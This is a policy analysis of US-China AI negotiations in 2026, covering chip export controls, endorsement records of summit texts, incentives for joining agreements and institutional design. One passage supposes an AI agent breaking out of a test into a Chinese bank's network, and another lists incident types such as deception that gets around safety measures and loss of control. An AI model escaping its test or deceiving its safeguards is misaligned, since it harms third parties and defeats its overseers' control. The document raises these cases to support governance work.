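The American cabinet is openly divided over chip policy. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and on November 13, 2026, Bessent complained on television that it had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed International, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms have used advanced Nvidia chips. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had all wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, reported that Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick stalled (Caputo and Curi, 2026). Megaspeed says it takes American export law seriously, and in an earlier dispute it said there was no evidence that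 it had shipped chips to China illegally.

Bessent also said that Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved customers in China.

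Two days after Bessent's complaint, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centers. Commerce unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The law firm WilmerHale took the wording as evidence of a split between agencies. Its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also explains that Commerce had previously advised companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power, since nobody ships anything to the customer. Commerce had supported a bill to extend its authority to such services, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the new rule could therefore argue that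 Commerce lacked the authority to issue it.

Within hours, Trump softened the effect by telling reporters that he understood "both sides", that strong action could cause a "blow-up with China", and that he would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*).

Officials in Beijing understand that divisions within the administration are driving the latest controls, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump himself, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A personal relationship is a fragile basis for an agreement on AI. Bessent, who proposed the notification arrangement to China, is also the cabinet's most prominent advocate of tighter chip controls. A Chinese negotiator cannot easily tell whether a concession from Bessent would bind Lutnick,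 or whether Bessent would let one from Lutnick stand. Trump can overrule both, but he leaves office in January 2029.

### China

In October 2023, Xi Jinping set out China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its central claim is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", by which it mainly meant American chip controls. It wanted an international institution under the United Nations to govern AI.

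Agreements on AI give China standing. In the UN it can speak for countries that have little AI of their own and resent depending on American companies, and in talks with Washington it appears as an equal. In July 2026 it launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing also seems to take some of the dangers seriously. In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Such remarks are easy to make, but China's domestic rules also suggest concern. According to GCSP, a Chinese standards committee has set out a separate tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ operations, close to the reference point that South Korea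 uses.

The Communist Party wants control over AI at home mostly for political reasons, rather than to prevent accidents. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values", and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government can already order Chinese developers to test or withdraw a model, so an international duty to do so would add little at home. It might also let foreign inspectors learn how the state uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Beijing therefore has good reason to prefer texts that leave each government in charge of its own companies.

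Many Chinese commentators suspect that safety rules would preserve the American lead. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls regardless. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organization, warned at the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

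Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the rule. If both countries froze their total compute at present levels, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China. Beijing would be foolish to accept that without large compensation. A ceiling on the size of any single training run would instead bind American developers first, because they have far more compute to put into one model, and Chinese developers could then catch up. A rule that developers must be able to monitor or withdraw their models would fall hardest on China, because many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

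China's diplomats have supported a ban on autonomous weapons so narrow that it would probably affect few real systems. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on these weapons, they distinguished "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones. To be unacceptable, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Armed forces have little reason to want a weapon that meets all five conditions, so China can support the ban while its own forces continue to develop almost everything they are likely to use.

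Chinese opinion varies. In March 2024 several prominent Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in Beijing to call for "red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Outsiders see much less of the debate inside the government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) contends that both governments still lack a structure that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. When the two governments first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, while the American team came largely from technology and security offices. This kind of mismatch can make a meeting unproductive even when both sides want a result.

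### Shared terms for risk

Chinese and American officials also lack a common vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (avoiding accidents) and security (protection against enemies). A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a model that escapes its operators, a foreign cyberattack or a chatbot that criticizes the Party. American usage has also become less clear. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), a phrase that researchers generally reserve for AI far beyond human ability.

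The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, addressed this problem in a September 2026 article proposing shared terms for AI risks. The article does not commit the government, but the think tank's link to the ministry makes it better evidence of official thinking than a professor's essay.

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks out of a test and into a Chinese bank's network. The laboratory's staff would call it an accident, but the bank's defenders would see an intrusion from an American address, which looks exactly like an attack. If the two governments have promised to report "serious AI accidents", American officials have to decide whether this was one, and Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe them. Both decisions would be easier if the governments had agreed in advance on a definition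 based on what the system did, regardless of intent.

GCSP's article suggests that such a definition might include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failure of safeguards against biological misuse, deception that gets around safety measures, and significant loss of control. Developers would report these events within about 72 hours. The article finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It promotes a report that calls for a global compact, so it probably overstates the agreement. It claims that nobody disputes the four risks but also calls loss of control the most debated of them.

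The Chinese proposal has a nuclear precedent. China led the five recognized nuclear powers in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015. The glossary gave diplomats a common reference in four languages, but it limited no weapons, and China's own arsenal has more than doubled since then. Shared terms for AI would also be a modest achievement, useful mainly if the governments then used them to make commitments to each other.

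### Russia, the European Union and India

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. USIP, a research institute established by Congress, cites this remark as the clearest statement of a winner-take-all view. Russia has not come close to leading in AI. Western governments have restricted its access to advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by early 2025 Putin had told his government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a leading AI developer, to cooperate with China on AI.

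Russia's claim to major-power status rests on its nuclear weapons. Its leaders want Washington to treat them as equals on strategic questions, and they may want limits on any American use of AI that could threaten Russian missiles or submarines, but they do not want limits on their own forces. Russia and Ukraine both use AI to help drones find or follow their targets, and neither will readily give up the technique during the war. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons and that any discussion belongs in an expert group under a 1980 weapons convention. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any proposal there. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against.

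Exclusion has also shaped Russia's behavior. The hosts did not invite it to Bletchley or to the first international summit on military AI, so it had no chance to influence those texts and little reason to defend them. It cooperates more readily in groups that include it. In July 2025 it joined China, India and the other BRICS members in a statement that put the United Nations at the center of AI governance. Even where it is included, though, it does not always agree. In September 2024 Russia tried to amend the UN's Pact for the Future, which includes a section on AI, to rule out interference in countries' domestic affairs. The General Assembly set the amendment aside by 143 votes to 7. Putin also attended the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 and met Trump and Xi together, but the understanding on military AI that Bessent later described came from Trump's meeting with Xi alone.

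The European Union wants binding rules for commercial AI and has written its own, although its members keep military AI outside them. India's priority is access to AI, and Narendra Modi has called for common governance that also opens the technology's benefits to poorer countries. His government hosted the 2026 summit in New Delhi with that aim. India has been much more guarded about rules on weapons, since it has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders. It did not endorse the texts from the first two summits on military AI, and in December 2023 it voted with Russia against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

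### The record since 2023

The table covers nine texts. Four come from the AI summits that began at Bletchley, and three come from a separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The last two are General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so a state could "join the consensus" by not objecting, which shows less support than signing or co-sponsoring a text.

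| Text | Host or lead sponsor | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No (no invitation) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Yes | No | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France and India | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
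| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No (no invitation) |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | No | No | No |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsor | Joined consensus |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Co-sponsor | Lead sponsor | Joined consensus |

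Who drafted a text only partly explains which powers endorse it. The United States and China each supported their own UN resolution and co-sponsored the other's, and both endorsed texts led by British, Dutch and Indian officials. Authorship also cannot explain why China signed at Bletchley but refused six months later in Seoul, since Britain was a host both times. It better explains the behavior of the Trump administration, which in 2026 endorsed the international AI text it had organized itself in Chapel Hill more enthusiastically than any other.

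Another possibility is that the powers sign only texts that do not bind them. None of the nine texts is legally binding, yet the United States turned down two and China three. A lack of legal force was therefore not enough to win their support, but it may be necessary. Neither China nor Russia has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a binding treaty. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it and so has no duty to carry it out.

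The remaining explanation, that powers prefer narrow texts, fits the record poorly if "narrow" refers to subject matter. The two UN resolutions and the New Delhi declaration cover development, education, safety and many other subjects, and the United States and China backed all three. The REAIM texts deal only with military AI and received less support. About 60 countries endorsed the first and a similar number the second, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the third.

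China seems to have become less willing to sign as the texts became more detailed. At Bletchley, governments agreed that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, ministers discussed thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and gave examples such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human oversight. The REAIM texts also became more specific. The call to action from The Hague was general, while the Seoul "blueprint" included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China refused to endorse the blueprint in September 2024. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control such decisions, so Beijing probably did not object to that principle. It may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to exchange that promise directly with Washington.

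American support for these texts has followed the change of president more closely than any feature of the texts. The United States supported all six that appeared under Biden and one of the three that have appeared under Trump. USIP connected the refusal in Paris to Vice President JD Vance's argument that heavy regulation would stifle innovation. The New Delhi declaration a year later is harder to explain. Like the Paris declaration, it was broad and came from a summit about the public benefits of AI, but American officials signed it, even though the head of their delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The Indian hosts had described their main initiatives as voluntary and written a good deal about spreading the technology, which suits an American government that wants to export it.

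Russia's column is weaker evidence of what Russia wants than it looks. Several entries reflect the hosts' decisions as much as Russia's, and Russia could consent to the two UN resolutions by not objecting. Its vote against the 2024 resolution on military AI is more informative, because Russia freely chose to oppose a text that only encouraged discussion.

The United States and China both turned down the text on military AI from the 85-country conference in A Coruña. Nine months later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on a shorter principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A narrow commitment does seem easier for the two countries to accept when each is dealing only with the rival whose restraint it wants.

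## What can be offered or withheld to bring a major power in

A government that gains too little from an AI agreement to join may still do so if others offer it something more or make staying out worse for it. Advanced AI chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States can offer China or withhold from it. Washington loosened its controls on these chips at the start of 2026 and tightened them again in November, but it did not publicly ask China for a commitment on AI in return either time.

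### The condition for joining

A state will join when membership, plus any transfer it receives for joining, is worth more to it than staying out. The transfer can be money, technology, access to markets or anything else the state wants. The states that provide it must gain more from the new member than they give up.

Suppose staying out is worth 60 to a country and joining is worth 50, because the agreement would make it give up some profitable projects. The existing members would gain 30 from its entry. If they pay it 20, the country ends up with 70 and the members keep a gain of 10. Any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off.

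Now suppose the country's leaders believe their own developers are about to take the lead in AI, so that staying out is worth 90 to them. They would join only for a payment of more than 40, but the members would lose by paying more than 30. No payment would be acceptable to both sides, even if the leaders are wrong about their prospects.

The members could then try to make staying out less attractive. If export controls reduced the value of staying out from 90 to 65, a payment of 20 would be enough, since it would raise the value of membership to 70. But this works only if the controls end when the country joins. If its leaders expect the controls to continue regardless, the value of membership also falls by 25, and the gap is 40 again.

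Rivals may also doubt each other's promises. If the country in the first example saw only an even chance of receiving the promised 20, the promise would be worth 10 to it, and it would have no reason to join. A transfer between rivals can also harm the giver more than it helps the recipient. Giving China chips worth 20 to it might mean a loss of 35 for the United States, once American officials counted the help the chips could give to China's armed forces. If Chinese membership were worth 30 to the United States, it would be worse off making the deal.

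### Possible offers

Benefit-sharing refers to efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or profits. Much of the research on benefit-sharing focuses on poorer countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for instance, suggests that sharing technology could persuade states not at the forefront of AI to join a treaty.

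China is a harder case because it would have to give up much more. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 essay on what the United States could offer other states, distinguishes benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which changes the balance between giver and recipient. The essay argues that if the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, it might have to share control over its most advanced models. Otherwise, China could give up its program while the United States kept the technology for itself.

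The table compares the main offers, with the United States as the giver.

| Offer | Who pays | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on the developer's servers | The developer, or a government that subsidizes access | Yes, within hours | Somewhat, though the developer can filter and monitor use |
| Copies of models | The developer, which loses its trade secrets | No | Yes |
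| Chips | The buyer pays the price; the United States gives up part of its lead | Only future deliveries | Yes, since the owner can train any model |
| Rented compute | The same | Yes | Less, if the provider monitors use |
| Shared revenue | AI companies or taxpayers | Only future payments | Not directly, but money buys chips |
| Safety research | Whoever funded the research | No | Occasionally |
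| Tariff relief | The treasury and the firms that lose protection | Yes, quickly | No |
| Recognition as an equal | Mainly allies who fear a deal over their heads | Partly | No |

Access through a developer's servers is the easiest to control. The developer can supply an older or more specialized model, slow it down, block certain answers and cut off a customer at any time. These controls reassure the country offering access but make the offer less attractive to a rival, which would have to send its questions to American computers and could lose the service in a dispute. China also has capable models of its own. The same access could be very valuable to a country without an AI industry. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. It suggests,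 more speculatively, that a legitimate route to powerful AI could also make competition between states less dangerous.

President Trump has shown no interest in sharing models with China. At the end of the September 2026 summit, he claimed an American lead of at least a year and said, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News.

Sharing revenue would avoid handing over technology, and a state with a share of the leader's profits might be less inclined to sabotage the leader. But Congress seems very unlikely to approve large payments to Beijing. This offer seems better suited to middle powers, or to countries such as the Netherlands whose cooperation the United States needs to control the supply of chips.

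A state gives up less by sharing safety research, and there is a Cold War precedent. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea behind permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) attributes that cooperation to a clear common interest in avoiding accidents, and to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing weapon designs. Some AI safety research is harder to share safely. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information. Safety research also provides limited leverage, because if both sides benefit from sharing it, the giver has little reason to withhold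 it and the recipient has little reason to make a major concession in return.

Tariff relief spreads no AI capability, and China plainly values it, but a president can reverse it within days. When Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent. Trump said the two countries would renegotiate the deal every year, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). A benefit that both sides renegotiate every year is a poor exchange for a commitment that would be hard to reverse, such as dismantling a large data center.

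Recognition is the easiest incentive to offer, but the United States has already given China some by adopting Xi's phrase about strategic stability, so it has less left to offer. A seat among the founders of a new AI institution might still matter to China, which refuses in principle to follow rules that others wrote.

Governments can make revocable offers more believable by exchanging small steps. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China halting part of its AI program without dismantling it, so that it can restart if the United States breaks its word. The parties could also place valuable assets with a third party, and whoever cheats would forfeit theirs. According to the essay, these methods might stop working if one country's AI became so powerful that the country could break its promises with almost no consequences. The essay offers no solution to this problem.

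### The nuclear exchange

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed the members to help one another develop it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

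Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Far more could have tried to build them, since 31 countries were able at some point between 1939 and 2012 to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two routes to the material for a bomb. It is much less clear that the offer of civilian technology explains this restraint.

Civilian nuclear help may even have done harm. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* found statistically that countries that received it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

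Other scholars dispute the finding. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the ambition may lead to the help rather than result from it. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig attributes proliferation mainly to sensitive assistance, such as enrichment technology or weapon designs, and not to ordinary reactors. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that civilian programs also restrain governments, because they bring in inspectors and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions on fuel and equipment. Nobody can observe what the same countries would have done without the treaty, and some might have built their own facilities and admitted no inspectors.

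American protection is another possible explanation. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a long-standing arrangement in which the United States defends its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they explicitly renounce their own. In the 1970s Washington stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons program by threatening to withdraw this protection. Washington can't offer China anything comparable.

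The treaty also left a gap that later policymakers have had to offer incentives to close. Members may claim a right to enrich uranium for power stations, although an enrichment plant can also make material for a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment has published a proposal for the United States to "buy out" allies' sensitive programs with large packages of political, economic and military aid. Its rationale is that threatening allies is painful and that competing suppliers sell the technology on easier terms. The lesson for AI is probably to supply the service but keep the means of production, as a country can sell reactor fuel without selling an enrichment plant. Providing access to a model on its developer's servers is like selling the fuel, while shipping chips is closer to selling the plant.

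The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest for the United States and China. Most members of the treaty agreed to forgo weapons they did not yet have, while the leading powers kept theirs. China joined only in 1992, as one of the five countries entitled to nuclear weapons. It would be surprising if it now agreed to forgo AI capabilities that other powers kept.

### American chip policy in 2026

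Export controls work by withholding a benefit. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Shortly before, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* quotes him as saying that in certain technologies, including advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." This reasoning supported denying China the technology and left little room for restoring access in exchange for good behavior.

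Trump partly returned to the older approach. He decided to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, if Nvidia paid the US government 25 percent of the revenue. Commerce turned this decision into a regulation in January 2026. The published terms included nothing about how China develops or uses AI.

The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip by mid-May, but none had received any, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). In 2025 Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. The slow start to H200 sales suggests that the Chinese government valued independence from American suppliers more than many American officials had assumed, although the terms of the sale may also have put buyers off.

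The June restrictions, which had nothing to do with bargaining, began on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter did not detail the government's concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone that day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

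The US government lifted the order on June 30. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it affected customers in allied countries as much as anyone. If Washington now offers a government access to a model in return for joining an agreement, that government has already seen how quickly such access can end.

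In November, the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes. Total processing performance combines a chip's peak speed with the number of bits in each operation.

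National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips would exceed the limit. This limit is low. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take about ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the scale at which China's draft standards put a model in a separate tier. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting its chips among buildings. If a data center refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must presume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt.

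Data centers that already provide more than this amount have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers foreign data centers that use the chips to train models for the restricted companies. Separately, it requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies.

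The rule still has one large exception. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent chips there. Washington could monitor and withdraw this kind of compute access more easily than any other, so it is the kind Washington could most safely offer in a negotiation.

### Controls as leverage and as provocation

The argument that export controls give the United States bargaining power rests on China's dependence on foreign chips, which Huawei is far from able to replace. Beijing clearly wants relief. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If the United States removed its controls without asking for anything in return, it would give up something China might make concessions to get.

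Washington has made such an exchange before. In September 2025 it extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and the two governments then shelved both measures under the October truce. This is good evidence that export controls can win concessions. But it also shows that China can apply pressure of its own, and the exchange mostly returned both sides to where they were before the dispute.

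Opponents of the controls argue that they give China a reason to make its own chips. Trump made the same point on November 20, saying that if America won't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US-China trade truce leaves fundamental issues unresolved* reports that Beijing's economic plan to 2030 emphasizes technological self-sufficiency. If the plan succeeds, the controls will make staying out of an agreement less attractive, but only for a few years. But China had this goal by 2015, before the 2022 controls, so it would probably pursue its own chips even if Washington lifted every restriction. The controls may speed up the effort while denying it foreign equipment that would help.

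The argument about distrust seems stronger. The November rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The US Commerce Department also claimed that part of what the rule prohibited had been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier advice to companies. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A ministry has reason to complain about controls whatever their timing, but a government that sees new restrictions arrive during friendly talks has less reason to believe that concessions would end the old ones.

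Much depends on whether the United States would ever lift its chip export controls in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. If the United States wants the largest possible lead, China gains nothing by agreeing to limits, and the controls give it a reason to race. If the United States would accept a smaller lead in return for restraint it could verify, it would have to say which controls would end and when. Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Those sales would be allowed because the chips had aged, so China can expect them without promising anything.

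### Trade and the AI talks

There is no public evidence that the United States or China has traded a commitment on AI for tariff relief or chips. In October 2025 Xi proposed AI as one of several areas for cooperation, while the tariff cuts were part of an exchange over fentanyl. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the leaders had not specifically discussed Blackwell chips. The May 2026 Beijing summit produced neither a signed AI framework nor any H200 deliveries.

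The September summit looks more like a package deal. Alongside the AI incident channel, the two governments announced a two-month extension of the trade truce, further work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and Chinese purchases of American coal. They did not describe any of these as given in exchange for another. Leaders usually save announcements for summits, so the timing is weak evidence of a bargain. Bessent, who proposed the channel, also leads the trade negotiations, so a private understanding would be easy to reach and hard for outsiders to detect.

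Events in November point away from a direct exchange of chip relief for AI talks. A day after the tighter chip rule took effect, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. If Beijing had insisted on such an exchange, it would presumably have withheld its agreement. However, Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and they may amount to very little. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

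A chip dispute can damage the AI talks even if the two are not formally linked. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects a stronger reaction to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. He considers such restrictions a likely red line for China.

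An explicit link to trade would help negotiators find something to offer, since tariff cuts carry no military risk and farm purchases are easier to agree on than chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that starting with easy subjects could also build trust. But trade disputes are frequent, and the current truce expires on January 10, 2027. If the AI incident channel depended on the truce, a dispute over soybeans could cut off warnings about a dangerous AI system.

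## Rules that major powers accept, and how they leave

Chips or trade can make an AI agreement more attractive to a major power, but its government will also consider what the agreement covers, whether it is legally binding, who else belongs, how members vote and how a member can leave. These rules also determine how much the agreement can achieve.

### Why states choose the rules they do

The best-known theory of these choices comes from the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), they assume that governments deliberately choose rules that suit the problem they face. They look at five features of an institution: its membership, the subjects it covers, the tasks it gives a central body, control over its decisions, and its flexibility when circumstances change.

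"The Rational Design of International Institutions" predicts that states with strong reasons to cheat will restrict membership and give a central body more to do. It expects states that quarrel over who gains most to add subjects to the agreement, so that a loser on one can win on another. If some members contribute far more than the rest, it expects them to have more control. And when nobody can foresee an agreement's consequences, it expects each state to want more control over decisions and easier ways to adjust or leave.

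AI fits the last description well. The theory therefore suggests that the United States and China would insist on something like a veto and an easy exit. It also suggests that they would benefit from a central body to monitor them, since neither can easily see what the other is doing. No AI agreement has created such a body. The theory is better at explaining what would be useful to states than at predicting which of them will provide it. Case studies in the same journal issue supported several of its expectations, but Alexander Wendt, writing in that issue, objected that governments may simply copy institutions they regard as legitimate.

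An exit clause can make a state willing to join an agreement it would otherwise reject. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government if all goes well, but the government would lose 40 if a rival cheated or the technology changed unexpectedly. It puts the chance of such trouble at one in four. If it can never leave, the agreement is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40, or −2.5, and it stays out. If it can leave in time to limit the loss to 8, the agreement is worth 5.5, and it joins. But its rivals can leave too. If that made their promises so unreliable that the good outcome was worth only 2, the agreement would be worth −0.5, and the government would stay out despite the exit clause.

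### Subject matter and legal force

Negotiators can often reach agreement by leaving out the hardest subject. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet officials could not agree on inspections to detect underground nuclear tests. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, and in less than two weeks they and Britain finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and almost all of the later tests were underground.

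Governments usually leave military uses out of international AI governance. The mandates of the UN panel and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization cover only civilian AI. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty, but it excludes national defense. Leaving out military uses makes these arrangements easier for major powers to accept, but it also means they cannot reduce the dangers of military AI.

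Treaties are particularly hard to make in the United States, where they need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents therefore often prefer political commitments, which are not legally binding and which a president can make, and a successor can abandon, without the Senate. Such commitments can still achieve a great deal when both sides want the result. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from their forces without a treaty. However, the promises did not provide for inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its side.

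A binding text can also leave its members much freedom. The Council of Europe's convention lets each party decide whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or to address the risks they pose by other means. This made it easier for the United States to sign, but it also means a company may face quite different duties in two member countries.

Washington and Beijing may object more to what an AI agreement would require than to its legal form. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. These objections would apply to an informal agreement with inspectors as much as to a treaty. Both countries might accept a binding duty to report accidents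 if there were no inspectors, though neither could be sure that the other was reporting everything.

### Membership, vetoes and reserved seats

States that join an institution late have to accept rules that others wrote. China negotiated for 15 years before joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, and it had to accept obligations that did not apply to existing members. That experience probably helps explain why Beijing cares so much about being a founder of any AI institution.

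The strongest protection for a founder is the veto in the UN Security Council. A substantive decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) votes against it. American, British and Soviet leaders agreed on the veto at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, where the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that there would be no Charter without the veto.

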